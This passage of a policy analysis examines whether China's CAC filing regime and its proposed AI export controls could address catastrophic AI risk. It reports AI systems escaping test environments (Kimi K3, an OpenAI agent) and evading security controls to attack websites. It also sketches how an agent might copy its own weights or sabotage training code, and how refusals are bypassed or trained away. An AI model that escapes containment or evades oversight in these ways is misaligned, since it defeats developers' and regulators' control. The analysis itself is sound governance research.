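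In the general provisions of TC260-003, the technical document against which companies then assessed themselves, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI. Providers were to be cautious about systems that might be able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify", and to watch for the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The document that companies had to work through in order to file therefore included most of the dangers that worry specialists in catastrophic risk.

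TC260 included no test for the abilities named in the sentence. The assessment chapter covers training data, generated content and refusals, and the appendix of 31 risks lists none of these abilities. A developer could apparently complete the whole assessment report without mentioning them.

The draft national standard of May 2024 replaced the general provisions with an overview. In CSET's translation, the overview concerns "key issues that generative AI services currently face", such as cybersecurity, data security and the protection of personal information. The draft dropped the earlier references to long-term risks, malware and weapons.

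The final standard, issued in April 2025, did not restore them. It has no general provisions and goes straight from definitions to training data. Neither its list of risks nor its long appendix on assessment methods mentions self-replication, models deceiving users, or weapons.

A sceptic would say that when TC260 turned its guidance into a national standard, it kept only what regulators check. A more innocent explanation is that a standard is supposed to contain requirements an inspector can verify, not general warnings. TC260 also returned to the subject four months after the draft, when it published the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which Zhang, Kodama and colleagues say covers both weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control.

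The innocent explanation is plausible, but whatever TC260's reason, material on dangerous capabilities moved from a document tied to the filing into non-binding guidance that companies don't have to satisfy before launch. The standard that companies use to prepare their filings now contains less about dangerous capabilities than it did in early 2024.

### An agency built for censorship

Sceptics also doubt that the CAC could run tests for dangerous capabilities even if someone wrote them. Colville describes the agency as directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department. Angela Zhang thinks fear of losing control over public discourse has been the main driver of Chinese AI regulation, and the cases she cites fit that view. In April 2018, Chinese app stores temporarily removed ByteDance's news app Toutiao over inappropriate content, and the authorities then made the company add human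 oversight to align its recommendations with socialist values. By February 2023, the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to connect ChatGPT to their platforms. Later that year, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store on official orders.

These cases are somewhat reassuring because they show that the authority acts quickly and that large companies obey it. But none of them depended on what an AI system could enable an attacker to do, and staff who are good at spotting veiled political insults are unlikely to know whether attack code works.

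Incentives probably matter more than expertise, since a government can hire experts. If an official approves a chatbot that then mocks the leadership, screenshots will circulate within hours and his superiors will want to know who approved it. The harm from approving a model with unusual hacking skills may come much later, in another country, and nobody may trace it to the model. An official short of time would sensibly focus on political questions. This is an inference from the agency's position, not from its officials' testimony.

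Still, the argument from mission is the weakest part of the sceptical case, because agencies often take on new work. The CAC already assesses the security of data exports, which has little to do with censorship. A report from the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, calls information control a central goal of China's rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI, but notes that they do much else. The rules on recommendation algorithms also limit price discrimination and protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets.

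The shortage of expertise extends beyond the CAC. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the science of measuring AI safety as relatively immature in China and elsewhere. Other Chinese bodies do test for dangerous capabilities, so the CAC might be able to draw on their expertise.

### What a passed filing may hide

Approval could even do harm if people take it to mean more than it does. Levy and Perl, borrowing a phrase from the research on wording, warn that approval by benchmark will "falsely certify unsafe systems".

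Foreign governments could make this mistake. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed an AI safety pledge that included testing before release. Singer saw the pledge as a surprising agreement between Chinese and American developers about safeguards. Colville found that ten of the 17 had also contributed to the content standard, and he concludes that the standard is probably a fair guide to what the signatories meant by "safety and security". If so, a foreign official would be wrong to rely on the pledge for protection against catastrophic risk.

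Colville's inference goes too far for at least some of the signatories. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking, though it has not published the results. An updated pledge in July 2025 added a promise to assess the abuse of AI in "frontier fields". These companies' idea of safety can evidently include more than the CAC's standard requires. But such tests are voluntary, and the filing does not depend on them.

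The mistake could also happen inside China. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes Chinese efforts on the catastrophic risks of advanced AI as in a "zygotic state", apart from a new national association for AI safety. If the filing is the only official check that most models receive, a busy ministry might assume that somebody has already examined a filed model. Colville gives no example of an official or company making this mistake, and it would do damage only if somebody skipped another check because of it. For now it is a reason to be careful when describing what a filing number proves.

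### Where content rules do prevent misuse

Some of the 31 risks are not political. Giving a user a bomb recipe would presumably fall under the entries on violence, physical harm or other illegal content, even if the chatbot did not "promote" anything. The rules therefore already give Chinese companies a reason to block the crudest kind of misuse, in which unskilled people simply ask a chatbot for help.

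The techniques overlap as well. Developers train a model to refuse political questions by giving it examples of such questions paired with refusals, and developers everywhere use the same method for questions about weapons. The monitoring that Chinese providers must do after launch would also help against someone trying to plan an attack with a public chatbot.

Content rules overlap less with restraints on dangerous capabilities than they first appear to. Under the standard, a model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal content, and it must answer all others. But dangerous technical questions often look ordinary. Someone who wants to grow a pathogen may ask how to keep a bacterial culture alive, as a biology student might. The drafters also count accuracy and helpfulness as part of a model's safety. That makes sense for a medical chatbot, but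 an accurate and helpful answer to a question about a weapon is more dangerous than a poor one.

Filtering the training data, which Chinese industry analysts call "safe in, safe out" according to Bit Wise, looks more promising because a model cannot easily learn what it has never read. But the standard directs developers to remove illegal and unhealthy material, and most of the knowledge behind a cyberattack or a biological weapon is in lawful textbooks, research papers and published code. A developer could therefore follow the standard perfectly and still train a model on that knowledge.

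Refusal training also leaves a model's knowledge in place, changing only when the model uses it. Suppose a model can write working attack code and its developer trains it to refuse. The model may refuse all 300 times that testers ask it to break into a hospital's network, but still help a user who claims to own the network or who splits the job into small, innocent-looking requests. If the company publishes the model's weights, a hacker can train the refusals away.

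Some of the restraint lies outside the model. A reader who commented on Bit Wise's article watched DeepSeek's chatbot begin to answer a sensitive question and then delete the whole answer, and concluded that a filter sat between the model and the screen. This is one user's observation, but it fits the layers of monitoring that the standard requires. Some of the reticence was evidently in the model itself, because Colville reached it through an outside company and still got an evasive answer about Uyghur culture. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer avoids the outer filter and can retrain the model.

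The CAC cares about what the Chinese public reads, so a chatbot that has learned about Tiananmen but never mentions it does what the agency wants. A hidden ability to help with hacking or weapons is itself dangerous, because the people most likely to look for it are those who want to use it.

Refusals are even less useful against loss of control, where there may be no harmful request to refuse. Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a British testing environment, and a bank of forbidden questions would not have revealed this behavior. The Chinese standard has no test in which evaluators give a model tools and a goal and let it act on its own.

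## The case that the approval system can be redirected

Most of the sceptics' objections concern what officials test for. People who think the system can change accept much of that criticism but treat it as a reason to write new tests, which a government can do fairly quickly. It takes much longer to get hundreds of companies to submit their products and wait for official approval, which China has already done.

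### The gate that already exists

Hogue-Spears makes the argument most directly, in an August 2026 article for compliance officers that compares China with the United States. When American models with strong hacking abilities arrived in June 2026, the US government introduced three controls within a month. On 2 June President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government up to 30 days of access before a release. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide. The ban lasted 18 days. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, and it released the model broadly on 9 July.

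China had published its own procedure three years earlier. Companies there already gather evidence for the state and launch once officials accept it, so Hogue-Spears thinks Beijing would only have to ask for different evidence. He writes that capability review "requires no new legal theory, only new standards" on what triggers a review and what developers must file. He also sees an advantage in public requirements, because companies can plan for them. The written standard is public, but officials do not publish the questions they ask through their test accounts.

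Bit Wise raised the same possibility more cautiously in 2024, suggesting that if the filing worked as a licence in practice, it might become "a more formidable instrument for governing future frontier AI risks" than a simple registry. This is an aside in a study of procedure, and the study does not explain how the change would happen. But its interviews support the premise that the filing works as a licence, since officials could evidently keep a product offline over "content control or other safety issues".

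The CAC's staff specialize in content, so they would need help to judge hacking tests. According to Sheehan, the CAC already drafts its rules with experts from think tanks under other ministries, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and has those ministries co-sign the final versions. Researchers at the academy have since tested how readily models produce attack code. But Sheehan also wrote in 2023 that the CAC's lead might weaken once regulation moved from online content to areas such as frontier research, and he expected the science and industry ministries to gain influence.

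The new demands also look small next to the existing content rules. A company that already updates 10,000 blocked keywords every week and samples its training data by hand could presumably run some hacking and biology tests as well. Acting on a bad test result, however, could do more commercial harm than censorship does. A chatbot that avoids Tiananmen loses little commercial value, but a model that cannot find software flaws may also be worse at the programming work customers pay for. Some companies seem willing to accept that loss. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive abilities after the government proposed in October 2026 to ban exports of AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure.

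Hogue-Spears does not expect Beijing to stop anyone from building a powerful model, and he sees "little evidence of a halt". He predicts that agencies and trusted institutions would test a model first. Customers would then use it under their real names through monitored interfaces instead of downloading it, and consumers would later get a reduced version. These controls would make it harder for outsiders to misuse a model, but they would do much less about a model that escapes during training, before its developer has filed anything.

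### Four changes to the filing

Hogue-Spears briefly lists the necessary additions without going through each legal provision. Chinese officials could make some of these changes on their own authority, but others need a new rule.

| Change | Existing provision that could carry it | What would need amendment |
|---|---|---|
| A capability trigger | Article 16 of the Interim Measures, on graded supervision | Articles 2 and 17, to reach models that the public does not use |
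| Disclosure of cyber and autonomous abilities | The self-assessment report in the filing; Article 19, on inspections | The national standard, to make companies run the tests |
| Review after retraining or new tools | The duty to report changes to a filing; the standard's clause on "important" updates | The standard, to define "important"; Article 17, to hold back a release until officials have retested the model |
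| Access conditions | Article 10, under which providers state their intended users and uses | A law or State Council regulation, if the conditions are to work as a formal licence |

Officials could use a capability trigger to decide which of the services that already file should face harder tests. Article 16 directs regulators to write rules for graded supervision, and TC260's governance framework suggests grading AI systems by application, scale and level of intelligence. The CAC was reportedly considering such grading in 2024. Hogue-Spears is right that a new standard would be enough for this purpose. But a trigger might also have to cover a strong model that its developer uses only internally. Article 2 excludes that model from the Measures, and a standard cannot override them, so the CAC and its partner ministries would have to amend the text.

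Disclosure looks like the easiest change. The CAC issues the templates for companies' self-assessments and could add a section on hacking and autonomous action. Article 19 already lets inspectors require a company to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms. But a company can disclose only what it has measured. A developer that expects a high hacking score to delay its launch has a reason to test lightly, and an accurate report of a weak test would look reassuring. The standard would therefore have to prescribe the tests as well as the reporting.

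Chinese authorities do commission new tests. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that they had begun building a state-led benchmark for evaluating models. Its concerns include data leaks and hallucinations, which are quite different from cyberattack or loss of control.

Much of the system for reviewing changes after approval already exists, but it is loose because each company decides which updates are "important" enough for a new self-assessment. TC260 could define "important" to include retraining that raises a model's hacking score and new connections to a web browser or command line, through which a model can act on other computers. If each of the 346 services on the list in April 2025 had two such updates a year, the CAC would face almost 700 retests, about three times the number of new services it was then approving annually.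 A workable rule on updates therefore needs a capability trigger that limits retesting to the few models that warrant it.

Access conditions raise the hardest legal problem, because Article 17 does not provide for conditional approval. Officials could impose conditions informally by withholding acceptance until a company agreed to verify its users or leave out certain functions. But a formal power to approve a model only for some users would look like a licence, and China's Administrative Licensing Law does not let ministries create licences through their own rules. Creating one takes a law or a State Council regulation. The Interim Measures allow for such a licence, since Article 23 requires providers to obtain any licence that a law or State Council regulation prescribes.

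The sequence that Hogue-Spears predicts also has a gap, because it starts with a model that only agencies and trusted institutions can use. That service is not open to the public, so under the text of Article 2 the CAC's procedure would not apply while the most capable version was in use. Officials may read the rules broadly, as they reportedly have for some business products, but a developer could reasonably argue that it had no duty to file.

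Amending the rules need not take long. The CAC's 2023 generative AI rules took effect four months after their public draft. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took about six months, and those on deep synthesis just under a year. All three were complete new regulations, so changing two articles should be quicker. Still, some developers release several versions of a model in a year, so even a fast amendment could arrive a version or two late.

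### Frontier safety policies as part of the filing

Zhang and colleagues, four of whom work at Chinese universities, have developed the idea in the most detail. They propose approving a company's generative AI service only if the company has adopted a frontier safety policy and its model has passed tests for dangerous capabilities.

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published commitment to test for dangerous capabilities and to act at stated thresholds. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025. Each policy's central promise is that if a model gains a certain ability, the company will have certain safeguards in place. People who disagree about whether or when the danger will arrive can still agree on such a promise.

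The case for adopting such policies in China starts with the country's emergency management system. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should establish technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI. Two months earlier, the National Emergency Response Plan had listed AI security among the matters for mass monitoring and prevention, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases. China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and recovery. TC260's final guidelines for generative AI providers, issued in September 2025, use the same phases and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

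A safety policy belongs to the phases before a disaster, because choosing thresholds and safeguards in advance is a kind of prevention and repeating the tests is a kind of monitoring. Zhang and colleagues compare their aim to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. The emergency documents give officials a reason to act and a vocabulary they already use. But TC260's guidelines are not binding, so the proposal relies on the filing to make companies comply.

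Zhang and colleagues propose two changes to the filing. Companies already submit or keep records on their training data, annotation rules and plans for monitoring the service. The first change would add to these records a safety policy that, at a minimum, names several capability thresholds above the current model's level and states what extra safeguards the company would adopt at each one. The second would add tests for catastrophic risk to the security assessment, which already covers 31 risks. Regulators might, for example, require developers to run the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests on every new frontier model and report the results. The laboratory, a non-profit research institute, published a risk framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

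For example, a company might promise in its policy to offer a model only to verified customers if the model can complete six of the ten stages of an attack on a practice network, and not to publish the weights of a model that can complete all ten. If its current model completed three stages and the successor completed seven, the successor could go through the same content tests as before under today's rules, and the CAC might never learn of the difference. Under the proposal, the CAC would see the result and could hold the company to a promise it made before it knew how profitable the new model would be.

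Zhang and colleagues leave open who should set the thresholds, mentioning both the state and developers, who set them under California's 2025 law on frontier AI. They also do not define what it means to "pass" a capability test. A model with a high hacking score might still be safe enough to release to a small group under strict controls, so "passing" should probably mean that the company has put in place the safeguards it promised for that level of capability. Officials would then have to check those safeguards.

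The record of voluntary promises supports making such policies compulsory. The Chinese companies MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI signed international safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, promising to publish their safety frameworks. According to Zhang and colleagues, none of the three had done so, nor had five of the other 17 signatories. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues therefore want the requirement put into binding rules and eventually into a national AI law, which would be a firmer basis than a technical standard. A model law with no legal force, written by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, already includes a requirement that providers assess risks before and during deployment. It also proposes a licence for high-risk AI activities, according to Legal 500.

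The paper acknowledges several limits. Safety policies address dangers that people can foresee and measure, so they may miss the strangest ones. They depend on good tests, well-chosen thresholds and companies that keep their commitments. Government control may make the requirements rigid, and self-assessment lets companies hide or under-report problems. The policies mainly cover prevention and monitoring, so China would need other plans for responding to an emergency.

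Enforcement through the filing also limits the proposal. Zhang and colleagues want to reduce risk throughout research and development, but a company files when it wants to serve the public. A model that stays in the laboratory would escape the requirement unless the company had to write its policy before training began. Like Hogue-Spears, Zhang and colleagues also read more into Article 17 than its wording contains, though that matters less if officials keep testing models in practice.

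### How Beijing has extended its rules before

How likely this is depends partly on how Chinese regulators usually behave. Hogue-Spears claims that Beijing "extends instruments rather than replacing them". Sheehan reached a similar conclusion in 2023, calling the Chinese approach iterative because regulators who find a rule insufficient issue another that fills the gaps or widens the scope. The record supports this general claim but offers less evidence about dangerous capabilities.

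The algorithm registry is the best precedent for redirecting the approval system. It began in 2022 as a record of services already running. By 2024 the CAC was testing chatbots before launch, though the Interim Measures repeated the old wording on filing and security assessment almost unchanged and no law set out the new test. Officials who wanted to add questions about malware would therefore probably not wait for an amendment, and companies would probably comply. But the CAC could easily drop a test that is not written into law, and outsiders might not notice. The precedent is also limited because the CAC was still checking what the public would read.

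China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding an article on AI that took effect in January 2026. Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI innovation while strengthening ethical rules, risk monitoring and assessment, and security supervision. This is the only extension that reaches beyond the CAC's usual concerns, because risk monitoring could cover anything from leaked data to an AI system out of control. It also requires the least of companies. Legal 500 notes that the article contains no detailed compliance duties, though it gives later AI rules a basis in statute.

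It is unclear whether anyone has used that basis yet. The rules on human-like AI services, which the CAC issued three months after the amendment took effect, list the Cybersecurity Law first among their legal grounds. But the Interim Measures cited the same law in 2023, before it mentioned AI, so the citation is weak evidence. The legislation that the state planner announced in November 2026 may be a better test. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese news report, reports that a senior official of the planner promised safety standards, transition periods for companies and trial schemes for particular industries, and said that developers must disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. If such rules appear and rest on Article 20, the clause will have had an effect. They might equally create a new procedure that leaves the CAC's filing unchanged.

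The human-like AI rules, in force since 15 July 2026, show how the CAC writes a new trigger. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of speaking in order to provide continuing emotional contact, such as companion chatbots. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the occasions on which a provider must assess its service and send a report to the provincial cyberspace office:

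- when it launches such a service or adds such functions to an existing one;
- when new technology significantly changes the service;
- when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 active users a month;
- when it poses security risks that may affect national security or the public interest;
- in other circumstances that the CAC specifies.

None of these occasions depends on the public-opinion trigger. The duty to report again after a major technical change is close to what a rule on retraining would need, and the CAC could copy it into the Interim Measures. Provincial offices review the reports once a year and can order a new assessment or inspect a company on site. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment before listing it. The new rules add to the old ones, so providers still have to complete the algorithm filing. SESEC observed that the draft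 mostly built on the existing framework.

In about seven months, the CAC turned a draft into binding rules on a harm that the Interim Measures barely touch, and it tied those rules to what a service does and how it changes. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to see the system redirected.

The new rules still addressed harms that the CAC had worried about before. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) describes the background as growing risks to information security and a growing risk that users become emotionally dependent. The CAC's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms forbade designs that made users addicted, and Article 10 of the Interim Measures requires providers to keep children from relying too heavily on generative AI. The list of forbidden content in the new rules opens with harm to national security and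 subversion, as in the older rules.

The rules also exclude the products that matter most for catastrophic risk. They don't cover work assistants or scientific research, and an AI agent that could break into networks is more likely to be sold as a work assistant than as a companion. The security trigger applies only to companion services, though it might sound broad enough to cover almost anything. Its wording also became shorter. The December 2025 draft, which Huanqiu published, mentioned a lack of security measures and risks to the lawful rights of individuals and organisations, but Han Kun (2026), a Chinese law firm, lists neither in the final version. The penalties are small for a large developer. Fines stop at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even where a violation has harmed someone's life or health, though the authorities can also order a company to end the service.

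Another 2026 rule, the ethics review measures that took effect in March, comes closer to addressing dangerous capabilities but also shows a risk in relying on the CAC's filing. The measures require outside experts to re-examine three kinds of high-risk project, including highly autonomous decision-making systems for safety-sensitive settings. That category is about as close to a capability trigger as Chinese rules on AI research have come. According to Han Kun, a project can skip the expert review if it has already completed a filing under the CAC's rules and that filing included an ethics review. Other regulators evidently trust the filing enough to accept it in place of a second check. But if the ethics review in a filing covered mainly content, an autonomous system could receive less scrutiny because its developer had already filed with the CAC.

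When the problem was an AI system's actions, officials have sometimes responded without using the CAC's filing. Early in 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency response team warned that it might misread an instruction and delete emails or core production data, and the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned that attackers could take it over. Central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. Zhang and colleagues present the episode as a sign that China's existing apparatus can respond to autonomous AI, and it did respond quickly. But in their account, the response consisted of warnings, guidance and restrictions on state bodies, and did not involve the CAC's filing.

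The clearest example of an existing control being given a new purpose comes from another ministry. The commerce ministry has been adding to its catalogue of restricted export technologies since 2001, and in 2020 it listed algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok. A draft from October 2026 would extend the catalogue to frontier models that pass capability thresholds. According to ChinaTalk, companies had to start registering these exports before the list was final, which the ministry had never required with an earlier draft. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson saying that the aims are to prevent misuse and ensure that AI "remains under human control".

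Hogue-Spears can fairly count this as support for his view of how Beijing works, but it is weaker support for his view of the release gate. Officials put their thresholds for advanced models in a catalogue that governs what leaves China. The CAC's filing, which governs what the Chinese public can use, still has no such thresholds.

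## Which models and stages the rules can reach

The CAC examines a service just before it opens to the Chinese public. By then the developer has trained the model, tested it and probably used it on its own projects. After launch, others may install the model abroad, download it or change it. How far the filing could restrain catastrophic risk depends on how many of these stages the law reaches. Hogue-Spears thinks Beijing could easily extend the filing, but he concedes its main limit, which is that the Interim Measures "regulate the service, not the model".

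The export rules that the commerce and science ministries proposed in October 2026 reach some of the stages that the CAC's rules miss.

### Seven stages in a model's life

| Stage | The CAC's rules | The proposed export rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No review; officials see records of the training data only if the company later files | No effect while the technology stays in China |
| Internal use | Exempt | No effect while the technology stays in China |
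| Public service in China | Algorithm filing and normally large-model filing | No effect |
| Sale to businesses in China | Usually the algorithm filing alone | No effect |
| Service abroad | No effect unless the Chinese public can use it too | Online access is free; installing a restricted model on servers abroad needs a licence |
| Release of weights | No separate procedure | Automatic licence for a restricted model; no control once the weights are public |
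| Modification by others | Filing only if someone offers the result to the Chinese public | No effect on weights already public |

CAC officials test the model itself at only one of these stages, when a company wants to offer it to the Chinese public. A company that sells a model to Chinese businesses usually needs only the algorithm filing. If a customer builds a public chatbot on the model, the customer files that chatbot. If the customer is a power company that connects the model to its own control software, probably nobody tests it, although officials may call in some business products. The Measures cover what people in China see and read, so a company that offers a chatbot only to users in Brazil doesn't have to file it.

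The March 2026 ethics review measures apply during research, but a developer training a general-purpose model could reasonably argue that it is not building an autonomous system for a safety-sensitive setting.

### The exemption for research and internal use

Article 2 applies the Interim Measures to services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A laboratory does not have to file even if a thousand of its engineers work with an unreleased model every day, and neither does a bank that installs a model for its staff.

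Exempting internal research makes sense for a regulator of public opinion. If an engineer gets a forbidden answer about Taiwan while testing a model, the public doesn't see it. Requiring developers to file every experiment would slow research without changing what the public reads.

The exemption matters more for loss of control than for misuse. An outsider who wants help with a cyberattack needs access to the model, so a check before public release comes at about the right time. But a model can act against its developer's intentions without any outside user, and its best opportunity is inside the laboratory, where the newest version runs first. Testers there sometimes switch off the safeguards that a public product would have, and engineers give agents access to the company's code and computers so that the agents can do useful work.

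A developer might use an unreleased agent to improve the software that trains its next model. If the agent misbehaved in the way specialists fear, it could copy its own weights to a rented server or leave a flaw in the training code that goes unnoticed until the next model is in use. The company might not write its self-assessment for the CAC until months after the damage.

No Chinese model is known to have done this. But the milder incidents so far happened during training or testing, not in conversations with the public. OpenAI's agent left its sealed environment during a training run, and Kimi K3 broke out of a British test environment. Ding and Anderson also say that Anthropic and OpenAI reported cases in the summer of 2026 of their models evading security controls and attacking other organisations' websites.

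The exemption would also give developers a lawful way around any capability test that officials added to the filing. A company whose model scored too high could keep it for internal use only and sell a weaker version. The public would be safer from misuse, but the strongest model would keep running without official review.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when the US government barred foreigners from two of its models.

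A developer that publishes a model's weights gives every downloader a complete copy. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2.5 trillion parameters takes up 2.5 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Running a model that large takes servers that few individuals own, though a criminal group could rent them. The developer can delete its own copy and close its service, but it cannot delete the downloaded copies. The licence may not restrict downloaders either. The Chinese magazine 南风窗 (Nanfengchuang) notes that DeepSeek published its V4-Pro model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it.

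The CAC's powers after launch all work through the provider and depend on the provider still controlling the model. If the provider retrains a model whose weights it has already published, the original version stays in circulation.

Publishing a model's weights also limits what a test before release can establish, because users can then train the model further on their own data, connect it to hacking tools or run many copies together. An evaluator therefore has to estimate what a skilled user could get the model to do, which is harder than measuring what it does during the test.

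Chinese developers publish their weights anyway because openness, according to ChinaTalk, has won them trust and users around the world, though at the cost of revenue. Hogue-Spears considers open weights China's most successful way of distributing AI globally, especially in poorer countries, and he expects open release to be Beijing's hardest decision.

Some companies have become more careful about releasing model weights. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, since a company can charge for a model that nobody can download. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August 2026.

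### Manus and the meetings with developers

The commerce ministry's export proposal followed a takeover that Beijing had to undo. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. According to 南风窗, several Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the state planner prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to cancel it, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. In 南风窗's view, the case did much to push the ministries towards tighter controls on AI exports.

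According to Hogue-Spears, the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the summer of 2026 to discuss restricting overseas access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. His article is the only source cited here that describes the meetings. If he is right, officials can discuss a model with its developer before its release, without a filing or a legal trigger. But their concern in these meetings was foreigners' access, and Hogue-Spears does not suggest that they asked whether the models were safe to run.

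The ministry has since said in a Q&A on the export proposal that it consulted the main companies beforehand, without naming them. The proposal was narrower than what the meetings reportedly covered, because it would still let foreigners use restricted models online. The companies may have talked the ministry out of a stricter rule, but no public evidence shows whether they did.

### What Announcement 48 would control

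On 16 October 2026 the two ministries issued Announcement 48, which proposes to add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The official text, 商务部 (2026), lists 23 in AI, five in biomedicine and 12 in solar power. Of the AI technologies, the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six that would be banned from export and 17 that would need a licence.

The thresholds are in an annex. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's guide for exporters, and Colville, in his newsletter on Chinese AI, both go through the entries. These matter most for catastrophic risk:

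| Technology | What brings it under control | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous malicious code | High success rates at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sealed test environments and self-replicating, with the ability to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Ban |
| Agents for highly sensitive uses | High performance, in critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Ban |
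| Models trained on "core data" | Data whose leak could gravely threaten political security, the economy or social order | Ban |
| Core technology of large models | At least 10^26 training operations, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten | Licence |
| Tools for finding software flaws | Performance above set benchmarks | Licence |
| Agent technology | For example, planning chains of 20 or more subtasks, or choosing correctly among 200 or more outside tools at least 90 percent of the time | Licence |

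"Core technology" includes the weights, important intermediate versions of the model, the source code, the architecture, and methods for faster training and use. Another entry requires a licence for models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class than core data. The Straits Times reported this condition and the size limit as one rule, but both law firms list them separately. On their reading, a model above the size limit needs a licence regardless of its training data.

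The three tests for large models differ in how many Chinese models they cover. A 2023 order by President Biden set the threshold of 10^26 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses it. ChinaTalk, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, found that no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had reached it. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would already cover the largest.

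Four Chinese models had crossed the 2-trillion-parameter threshold, including Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. Developers short of computing power often use a design called mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of the model for each piece of text. One of the four is Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, whose name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters with 95 billion active at a time, or about 4 percent. Training compute depends mainly on the active part, so a threshold based on compute alone would understate such a model's capability. ChinaTalk therefore considers total parameters a much better guide to the strongest Chinese models, but adds that a developer could keep a model just below a parameter threshold.

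The top-ten test is the vaguest. A model can meet it through rankings by mainstream testing organisations or large industry platforms, at home or abroad, on overall performance, specialised abilities, number of uses, safety, training efficiency or other measures. No official list names the organisations. A mediocre model could qualify because it is widely used, and another could qualify because it is among the ten safest in the world, though safety is an odd reason to restrict a model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters, but 南风窗 places it in the global top ten.

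### What counts as sending a model abroad

The same restricted model could face different rules depending on how it reaches a foreign user. The commerce ministry's Q&A sorts the routes by whether the technology itself leaves China. The technology stays in China when a foreign customer uses the model through an app, a website or a programming interface, so the exporter needs no licence. Small versions that run on the customer's own device also need no licence. The company does need a licence to install the model on a customer's servers abroad. If it installs the model on its own cloud abroad or publishes the weights, the ministry may grant an automatic licence.

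The Q&A exempts online access to models on the restricted list and does not discuss online access to technologies on the banned list. The exemption makes sense as a control on technology transfer, since an online customer cannot copy the weights. But a hacker can still use the model's abilities online. Online access is less dangerous than a download because the developer can watch for suspicious use and close the hacker's account.

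The banned list also covers autonomous malware only when someone exports it. A Chinese company could build the malware, run it in its own laboratory and sell it to a customer in China without breaking the export rules.

The catalogue excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Akin reads this exclusion as applying to all the AI entries, including the bans. The catalogue would therefore not restrict the copies of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's models already in circulation. ChinaTalk points out that the exclusion also gives developers a reason to publish models before the catalogue becomes final.

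### Registration in the meantime

The proposed bans and licences have no legal force until the ministries adopt them, but a temporary duty to register began on 16 October. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under a foreign owner's control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. ChinaTalk reads the clause on foreign owners as a response to the Manus deal, because a start-up could no longer escape Chinese jurisdiction by moving its headquarters.

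On the form, the company enters its own details and the recipient's, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. The company itself decides whether its technology is on the list. The form also has a field for exports made without a contract, which, according to ChinaTalk, may refer to open-source releases and to code shared between companies in the same group.

Registration does not seem to delay companies much. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, a Chinese technology news report, relays a 22 October post from a social media account run by the state broadcaster. The account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, all within six days of the announcement. The source is friendly to the government, and the post mentions no company that had trouble.

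The announcement does not say the ministry can refuse a registration. ChinaTalk thinks officials want better data before they decide what to license. The CAC's algorithm filing also began as a simple record, before officials started to test chatbots.

### The ministry's reasons

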